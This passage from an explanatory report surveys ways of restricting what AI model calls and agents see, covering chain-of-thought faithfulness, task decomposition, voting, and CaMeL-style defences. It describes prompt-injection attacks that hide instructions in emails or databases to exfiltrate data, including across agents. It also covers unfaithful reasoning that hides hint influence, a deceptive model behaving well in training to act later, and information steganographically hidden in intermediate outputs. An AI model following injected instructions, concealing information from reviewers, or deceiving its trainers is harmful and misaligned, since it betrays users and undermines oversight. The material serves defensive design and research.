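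The averages don't show how much the results differed between these tests. The user's suggestion lowered scores by 21.3 points for chain of thought, 9.2 for factored decomposition, and 29.1 for sub-questions answered in one context. The run of A's made little difference to any of the three methods. Isolating the sub-questions seems to be what helped against the user's suggestion, because answering them in one context did worse than plain chain of thought.

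A small loss shows that a method resists these particular hints, but not that the written reasoning produced the answer. A model whose answers depended on neither the hints nor its written reasoning would show no loss.

### Where the hint gets back in

The user's suggestion can't influence the calls that answer sub-questions unless the splitting call copies it into a sub-question. But the splitting call and the final call both receive the original question, including the suggestion. The splitting call could write sub-questions that favour the suggested answer, and the final call could ignore sub-answers that count against it. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without giving a reason.

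The experiment doesn't show which of the two calls caused the remaining 9.2-point loss. A builder could find out by removing the suggestion from one call at a time. If the final call caused the loss, giving it the question without the suggestion should fix most of the problem.

### What newer models change

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, seem to disclose hints more often than the models of 2023, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, using only one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. It also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time.

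Whether the answer depends on the written steps is a separate matter, and here the newer evidence is more encouraging. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which every intermediate step has one correct value. A model tracks four letters in four boxes while the instructions swap pairs of boxes:

| | Correct working | Working after Xin's kind of edit |
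| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A B D (edited) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B A D C | C A D B |

A model that relies on its own text should end with C A D B. This test avoids the ambiguity of the earlier corruption test because every edit has a known consequence. The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models followed it 97–100% of the time. Post-training made almost no difference in models with four billion or more parameters.

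Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models often depend less on their chains of thought. Xin's result probably differs because the task requires written steps. Without them, every capable model did no better than guessing once there were four or more swaps. Xin tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters and turned off Qwen3's long reasoning, so a frontier model might manage more swaps without written steps.

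These results suggest that splitting a question improves faithfulness most when the model could have answered without writing out any steps. In the 2023 experiment, the model already got 79.7% right that way. On a task the model can only do by writing out steps, those steps already have a strong influence on the answer.

### Inferring without seeing the question

A stricter design keeps the question away from the call that draws the conclusion. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, built one at DeepMind for logic problems that come with a list of facts:

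1. A selection call sees the question and the list, and picks the facts for one step of reasoning.
2. An inference call sees only those facts (and some worked examples) and writes a new fact that follows from them.
3. The system adds the new fact to the list and repeats the process a fixed number of times. The last new fact is the answer.

Suppose the question is "What colour is Greg?" and the list includes "Greg is a lion", "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white". In the first round, the selection call picks the two facts about Brian, and the inference call writes that lions are white. In the second round, the selection call picks this rule and "Greg is a lion", and the inference call writes that Greg is white. A reader can see that the answer depends on a rule inferred from a single lion.

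When Creswell and colleagues let the selection call write freely, it often made up facts, so they had the model score every fact on the list and took the most probable one. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also limits the selection model to the supplied statements.

The restriction improved performance on ten sets of logic problems. A seven-billion-parameter model got 58.75% right with Selection-Inference and 41.32% with chain of thought. A model 40 times as large got 44.03% with chain of thought. But the problems suited the method, because each had a definite answer and supplied all the necessary facts along with some irrelevant ones, which the selection call could filter out.

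Readers can easily check the inference steps, but they still can't see why the model chose the facts it did. In another experiment, the team trained one model to select facts and another to draw inferences from them. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training updates. Even after 40,000 updates, the selection model was still worse at problems that needed more steps. Choosing the right facts early in a long proof takes planning, and the selection call's output doesn't include that planning.

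In the inference call, the model also uses knowledge from its training. Creswell and colleagues suspect that their larger model sometimes relied on this knowledge, for example that sheep are afraid of wolves, over a list that stated otherwise.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

A builder can also train a model to work under this kind of restriction. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* by Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), the model reads a question and writes 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone, without access to the question. The reasoning acts like a concept bottleneck made of ordinary text. "Markovian" describes a process whose next state depends only on its current one.

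Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely:

reward = ln *P*(answer | new reasoning) − ln *P*₀(answer | old reasoning),

where *P* is the probability from the model in training, and *P*₀ and the old reasoning come from a frozen copy of the original model. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty keeps the new reasoning close to text that the original model might have written.

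The table compares this with a version that could still see the question when it answered. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Before training | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
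| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The average loss of 3.6 points comes almost entirely from GSM8K and MMLU. On the other three tests, the two versions scored within about a point of each other. A builder should therefore measure the loss on the intended task, because the average could be badly misleading.

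Damaging the reasoning reduced the restricted model's accuracy by 8.9 points more, on average, than the other version's. Viteri and colleagues treat this as evidence that the restricted model relies on its reasoning, but its design almost guarantees that, because it can't see the question and has little else to base an answer on.

The model could still settle on an answer while reading the question, then write a justification that leads there. Viteri and colleagues think this is unlikely on hard problems but don't claim that the written reasoning is fully faithful. They found that Llama's reasoning helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answers, which is some evidence that the reasoning isn't in a code only Llama can decode.

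In factored decomposition, Selection-Inference and Markovian training, at least one model call still reads the whole question. That call splits the question in factored decomposition, selects facts in Selection-Inference, and writes the reasoning in Markovian training. Bias can enter at that step even if no later call sees the source of the bias.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) instead restricts a model's access to its own earlier reasoning. The model works in fixed-size chunks, and at the end of each chunk it keeps only the question and a short passage of its latest reasoning. With a budget of 24,000 tokens, models trained this way matched or beat models trained with ordinary long reasoning, and used less computing power. A model may therefore perform about as well without seeing most of its earlier reasoning, provided that it can carry forward what it needs.

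### How small errors add up

Dividing a long task into many calls also creates many chances for a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing corrects mistakes, then *s* steps all succeed with probability *p*ˢ. For 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable, this is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *r*:

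number of steps = ln *r* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a one-step test can therefore make the feasible task ten times as long.

Real models don't fully meet these assumptions, since their accuracy can change during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. The formula's basic idea still seems sound. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the decline in accuracy on long tasks fits a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

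Isolating each call reduces the irrelevant text that could confuse the model. But if a call receives a wrong intermediate result, the model usually can't detect the error, because the call doesn't include the steps that produced the result.

### A million steps without a mistake

In November 2025, a team from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin showed that voting can control these errors. They tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

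*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that makes separate model calls for every move in a disk puzzle. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which is small and cheap.

MAKER collects answers for each move until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. The team used *k* = 3, so an answer could win by 3–0 or 4–1, but a score of 3–1 required another vote. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

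1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p*, take 99.9%, which is close to what the team measured for responses of normal length.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

MAKER completed the puzzle without a single wrong move.

The expected cost is about *c* × *s* × *k* / (2*p* − 1), where *c* is the cost of one call and *s* is the number of moves. For this puzzle, that means roughly three calls per move, or 3.15 million in total. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle twice as long costs slightly more than twice as much. Giving each call more moves would be far more expensive, because calls rarely agree on a long sequence. By the team's formulas, 10,000 moves per call would cost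 more than 10,000 times as much.

Voting fails if the calls keep making the same mistake. To reduce shared mistakes, MAKER throws away any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both often accompany confused reasoning. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong responses that the paper reproduces, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

### Why the puzzle was a favourable case

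Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, and a short computer program could have done the same job. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they tested execution, not insight. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. Each call needs only the disk positions and the last move, whereas someone splitting up a contract dispute can't be sure that a short summary includes everything a call needs. The system can also count matching votes because each move has exactly one right answer, while two good paragraphs of legal advice would hardly ever match.

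In a small experiment, the team supplied no strategy and had model calls also propose ways to split the task and vote on them. With enough votes, the system got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny calls are safer, because developers can audit each one and the calls have little opportunity to work together towards harm. The experiment didn't test this. Nobody could read a million moves, so an auditor would need a program to check them, and such a program is easy to write for this puzzle but hard to write for most work. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, since with careful voting the calls would have carried out a harmful strategy just as reliably.

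Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, later tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two rows of *n* pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. The prompts again supplied the strategy. Most moves were easy, but on a few, a model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If *p* = 0.4 and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the formula gives the right answer only a 23% chance.

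With one move per call and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs at *n* = 16 but in none at *n* = 15, although the smaller puzzle takes fewer moves. If the model consistently gets even one move wrong, every run fails. The hard moves differed between models, so a mixture of models might get some of them right.

Pushkin and Abbé loosen the restriction where the votes disagree. The model then plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system takes its votes from those plans. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at *n* = 15, and the smaller o4-mini went from 0% to 76% at *n* = 13. The longer plans give the model a chance to notice that a move leads to trouble, but they make each call's reasoning longer and harder to check. If all the one-move calls agree on a wrong answer, the system accepts it without looking ahead. A builder relying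 on voting should therefore measure the error rate of each kind of step separately, since a good average can hide a kind of step that always fails.

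## Limiting what an agent reads and remembers

The model calls in the disk puzzle could only propose moves. An agent can send emails, make payments and delete files, so a bad decision can do harm before anyone reads the record. The main threat from outside is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

A builder has to decide which documents an agent reads, what it remembers between tasks and what it may pass to other agents. The table gives a strict version of each limit.

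| Choice | Strict limit | What a reviewer can verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The model that chooses the actions never sees text from outsiders | An outsider's text can't add an action |
| Memory | Each task starts with an empty context and no saved notes | Earlier tasks can't affect this one, except through files or emails that the agent opens again |
| Passing information on | Outsiders' text travels separately from instructions | An outsider's text can't become another agent's instructions |

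A reviewer can check all three by examining the software around the model, without having to interpret the model itself.

### An assistant that answers email

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent into a planner that never reads untrusted text and a reader that can't act. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to answer Dana's latest message and tell her when her order will arrive.

1. The planner gets the request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch Dana's latest email, have the reader find the order number, look up the delivery date, have the reader draft a reply, and send it to Dana.
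2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, which the planner can refer to by name but can't open.
3. The reader sees the email and returns the order number. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The software labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a security policy.

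Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for combining labels. Anything derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both sources may read the result.

| Value | Trusted? | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana's email | No | The user, Dana |
| Delivery record | Yes | The user, Dana, the sales team |
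| Draft reply, made from both | No | The user, Dana |

Dana is allowed to read the draft, so the software sends it. If the program had also given the reader a salary letter that only the user is allowed to see, the same limit would have applied to the draft, and the software would have blocked the email.

Now suppose Dana's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The reader may follow it, but the reader can only return text, and the program sends email only to Dana. The hidden instruction can still corrupt the reply, for example by making the reader return the wrong order number. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, stress that designs of this kind can't stop untrusted text from altering the content of an email.

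The guarantee is therefore weaker than non-interference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls it control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch that the planner didn't write.

### What the program doesn't explain

A reviewer can read the program before it runs and list every action it might take. After it runs, the labels show which sources contributed to each value. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys such records and describes how they connect sources, transformations and final uses, so that a policy can depend on where a value came from as well as what it contains.

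The planner's reasons are much harder to find, because the planner is a language model and its internal computation is as opaque as any other's. If it picked the wrong Dana from the address book, the program would show the wrong address but not why the planner chose it.

CaMeL's security argument also assumes that the planner is trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues point out that defences of this kind don't cover a model that misunderstands the task or makes something up. Such defences also wouldn't stop a planner with harmful goals from writing a harmful program. A reviewer might catch the program before it ran, but only if they could recognise the harm from the code.

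### Security and task success on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in an office, a messaging service, a bank and a travel agency. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents, with another agent coordinating them, and measured how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with labels that also cross between agents |
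| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without CaMeL, so most of the average improvement comes from older models. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

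Without CaMeL or any attacks, the agents completed 71.7% of the tasks on average. CaMeL lowers this figure, and Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a loss of 21.6 percentage points on average and 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in an email can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner anticipated. In several cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued anyway.

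The policy checks can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2. Without the checks, CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs and blocked 239 of the 240 attacks that ran to completion. With them, it succeeded in 18 runs and blocked all 231 such attacks. The separation of planner and reader therefore provided almost all the security in this test, partly because about two-thirds of the attacks needed an action that the user's task would never require. The checks matter more against attacks that misuse a planned action, which are a harder test.

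The same paper describes an agent whose checks are always on, but whose planner can specify in advance which outside data to trust. It succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and, across three models, blocked all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had changed the file. Labels can't help much here, because the task was to follow the file.

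Another way to handle such tasks is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using the model o3-mini could finish without human approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES, a relative of CaMeL that asks only when an action breaks the policy, finished 50.1%, and a version whose planner knows the policies finished 59.1%. This planner can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten steps.

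On WASP, a test of agents that use websites, this planner blocked every attack and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent. The tasks, commenting on a post or upvoting it, did not depend on the hidden text. A builder can therefore expect to lose little performance when the user's request already determines the actions, and much more when the agent has to read something to find out what to do.

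### Other ways to separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the one that CaMeL uses. The table applies them to an email assistant.

| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious email can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise or answer emails |
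| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | Change what the actions contain, such as the text of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each email and returns something very limited, such as yes or no | Get itself put in the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only through variables, and a reader without tools processes it | Change the text of a reply |
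| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | As above, but the planner writes a full program | Change the text of a reply, or which planned branch runs |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect any answer based on it, because this pattern guards against harmful text in the request |

With map-reduce, a separate model call can decide whether each email contains an invoice, so a malicious email can affect only its own classification. This works well for sorting emails but not for writing replies, which need more than a yes-or-no answer.

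Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to suit most email tasks, because untrusted text should rarely determine which actions to take. But in one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants, so the email has to influence what the assistant searches for. They warn that a hidden instruction could make the assistant search for sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. A person who approves each email before it is sent could easily miss them.

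### Passing text to another agent

An instruction that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach the next agent as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

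The coordinator's planner never saw the planted text, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent sent the summary to Julie and then to the attacker. The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. Every attack that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL worked this way.

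The remedy is to give each agent instructions, which its planner can read, and variables, which it can't. The software refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels as they move between agents. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The guarantee requires the software to track every dependency, which the current version doesn't do because it inherits some gaps from CaMeL's label tracking.

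### What an agent remembers

An assistant without memory has to relearn the user's preferences for every task, so builders have a good reason to let it keep notes. But a note derived from a malicious email could affect a task weeks later, when nobody would connect the task to the email. A reviewer needs the note's labels as well as its text to trace the effect.

*SPA* (2026) applies labels to agents that persist from one request to the next. Confidentiality labels keep information from people who aren't allowed to read it. Integrity labels keep untrustworthy information from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

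Labels become more restrictive as they accumulate. Suppose the planner opens a note that Ana, Ben and Caro may read, then another that Ben, Caro and Dev may read. From then on, only Ben and Caro may receive anything it writes. After it opens a few more notes, there may be no permitted recipients left. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

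A builder can delay this by keeping notes in variables and opening them only in side conversations. The language in *The LLMbda Calculus* has a command that copies the current conversation, uses the copy for one step and discards it. The result keeps its label, but the main conversation doesn't take on that label. Builders can also allow deliberate exceptions, such as releasing one secret value to one recipient. A reviewer can list these exceptions and judge each one, which is far easier than judging everything the agent has read.

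### Sub-agents with separate contexts

Developers also give agents separate contexts to improve performance. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to investigate different parts of a question. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, the system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. *Evaluating the Hype* quotes Anthropic recommending such systems for work that can proceed in parallel or that involves too much information for one context. Anthropic also reports that they use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the separate contexts.

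The same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan argued that agents should share their full working record, not just single messages. An agent that gets only a short description of its job doesn't know what the others have already decided. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone and gives the example of copying the game Flappy Bird. If one agent makes the scenery and another makes the bird, the two may not match, even if each agent followed its instructions.

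One argument against restricting an agent's context in coding is that small decisions have to fit together. A reviewer can easily check a short message between two agents, but the message may be short because it leaves out what the recipient needed.

In April 2026, Cognition partly changed its position and announced that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* reports that one agent writes the code and the others advise it, for instance by reviewing its work. The review system finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and 58% of them are severe. Having one agent do all the writing avoids conflicting decisions. It also makes changes easier to trace, because only that agent could have made them.

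### When a team of agents does better

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. The others used a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

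| Task | Single agent's success | Change with a team, worst to best design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so the best financial team succeeded 63.1% of the time. Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%.

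The financial work divided naturally, with one agent reading company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. When a team did the same task, one agent handled the recipe and another handled an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up budget that the team needed for reasoning.

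Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is shakier than it sounds. It comes from dividing two coefficients in a statistical model:

0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score.

But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That range alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The table also contains exceptions. One kind of team did better than single agents at office work, where single agents already scored 62.9%. Teams with a coordinator did much worse than single agents at command-line work, where single agents scored 34.4%. Whether the task divides into independent parts seems a better guide to when teams help.

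Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked alone and 4.4-fold with a coordinator, but these figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures, based on the agents' records. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

Larger teams can also be less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents building a web application, and rose as the team grew beyond that. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the result.

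### A short context doesn't make a model short-sighted

Researchers call an agent myopic if it cares only about its current task. Such an agent would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. A builder might hope to get one by giving an agent short tasks and no memory. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI alignment, distinguishes this trait, which it calls myopic cognition, from myopic training, which rewards a model only for its current task. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

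In the essay's test, an agent can press a button to gain 1 point in this episode, but it will then lose 10 points in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model would if it behaved well in training so that it could act differently after release.

Even an agent that cares only about its own episode might refrain. Suppose it expects the agent in the previous episode to reason exactly as it does. If both press, it gains 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from the earlier one, for a total of −9. If both refrain, its total is 0. It therefore does 9 points better by being the kind of agent that refrains, although its choice can't change what happened earlier. Deleting the agent's memory doesn't remove this motive, because every episode runs the same model and the agents don't need to exchange messages.

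Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button costs 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth, its expected loss is greater than the 1 point it would gain. An empty context could make this worse by removing clues about which episode the agent is in.

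One commenter on the essay argues that common reinforcement learning methods push reward-seeking agents to take the immediate point, as long as training includes similar situations, but still considers uncertainty about the agent's situation a notable concern. Myopia also isn't enough for safety, since a model could have the short-sighted goal of never pressing the button. A reviewer who confirms that an agent's memory is empty knows what information reached it, but not what it is trying to achieve.

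### Longer contexts and messages people can't read

Longer contexts weaken one of Anthropic's reasons for using sub-agents, because more information now fits into a single context. They also make it easier to follow Cognition's advice to share the full record. But a planner that reads everything in one context takes on the labels of every source, so a single untrusted source makes its output untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each source. These could keep labels useful in a long context, but an estimate that a source had little influence is weaker than a guarantee that it had none.

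Agents could also exchange internal values instead of text, which would be attractive for the same reasons as latent reasoning. The software could label these values as easily as it labels text, so a reviewer could still tell which sources might have influenced a message. But nobody could read the message, and the hidden computation would continue from one agent to the next, increasing opaque serial depth.

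Even messages in ordinary words could become harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will move from agents coordinated by prompts to agents trained as a team. Training agents together could change what the words in their messages mean, as joint training can give a concept bottleneck's scores meanings that their names don't suggest.

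## Testing whether information gets round a restriction

Training can change what a message means, so a builder has to test the trained system for leakage as well as check the design. Part of each restriction is mathematically guaranteed whatever the weights are, but the rest depends on what the trained components do within the limits of the design.

| Restriction | Holds by arithmetic | Depends on training |
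| --- | --- | --- |
| Small image patches | Pixels outside a patch can't affect its score | What the network responds to inside the patch |
| Concept bottleneck | Inputs with the same concept scores get the same decision | What else the scores carry |
| Separate model calls | A call can't use text it doesn't receive | What other calls write into the text it does receive |
| Written reasoning | Long computation has to pass through words | Whether the words mean what a reader takes them to mean |

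A reviewer can settle the middle column by reading the code and doing some sums. The last column needs experiments.

### Three routes for leakage

Suppose the lender now uses two components. A summariser reads the whole application, including the postcode, and writes a short summary of the applicant's finances. A decider sees only that summary. The postcode can still affect the decision in three ways.

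| Route | What it looks like at the lender |
| --- | --- |
| A permitted input already reveals the hidden one | The applicant's spending is all at shops on the north side |
| A permitted message carries extra information | Summaries say "forty thousand" for one side of town and "40,000" for the other |
| The work moves to an unrestricted part | The summariser settles the case itself, and mentions debts only when the answer is no |

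Shortening the summary may remove a code in its wording, but it doesn't help if the summariser has already made the decision.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. A hospital might therefore assume that a model given only the image has no information about race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The study used several large image collections and tested some of the models on data from other hospitals.

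The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model received | AUC for predicting race |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

The lower rows test the obvious explanations, and none comes close to explaining the result on X-rays. When the team then tried to destroy the information, the models still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was discernible. Removing any one square of a 3×3 grid made little difference, and in most cases the models did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. So a narrow receptive field like BagNet's probably wouldn't remove this information.

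The experiment shows that a model trained to diagnose disease could use race, not that it does. Gichoya and colleagues also couldn't identify which features the networks relied on. They mention an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays that reached an AUC of only 0.66, and suggest that its training method may explain the difference. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that those models inferred race from other differences between the patient groups.

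*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how models can predict race from four vital signs. Its models predicted whether intensive-care patients were Black or White with an AUC of 0.74. The patients were matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Oxygen readings from a clip-on sensor, which skin colour can affect, were the most informative. Models that used those readings reached an AUC of 0.72, while models that used oxygen levels measured through an arterial line reached only 0.60. A builder who knows this can change the sensor, but nobody knows what to remove from the X-rays.

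### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a pair of image networks that translate between two kinds of picture. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns a photograph into a map, and the other, *G*, turns a map into a photograph. Training rewards two things:

1. The output of each network should look like a real picture of its kind.
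2. Translating a picture and translating it back should return the original, so *G*(*F*(*x*)) should be close to *x*.

The intermediate map works as a bottleneck that people can read. It should contain roads and buildings but not the colour of a roof, yet the photographs reconstructed from it were nearly identical to the originals. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

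When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas of the map that had looked empty. To check that *G* depended on this pattern, they added random noise to the maps. Noise with a typical size of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, damaged the reconstruction about as much as noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes little from one pixel to the next, did hardly any damage, so most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

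A person who inspects the map therefore learns little about what *G* will produce from it. Chu and colleagues showed this by picking a photograph and searching for a slight change to an unrelated map that would make *G* output that photograph. This worked with virtually any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

This was a small experiment with images, where pixels can change in many ways that people can't see. Hiding information in text is harder because a reader can see every word, but the choice of words can still carry information.

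### Selecting words that give away the answer

Some classifiers have two parts. A selector reads a whole document and picks a few words, and a predictor classifies the document from those words alone. The model's arithmetic guarantees that the predictor receives only the selected words, and builders hope these words are the reasons for the decision.

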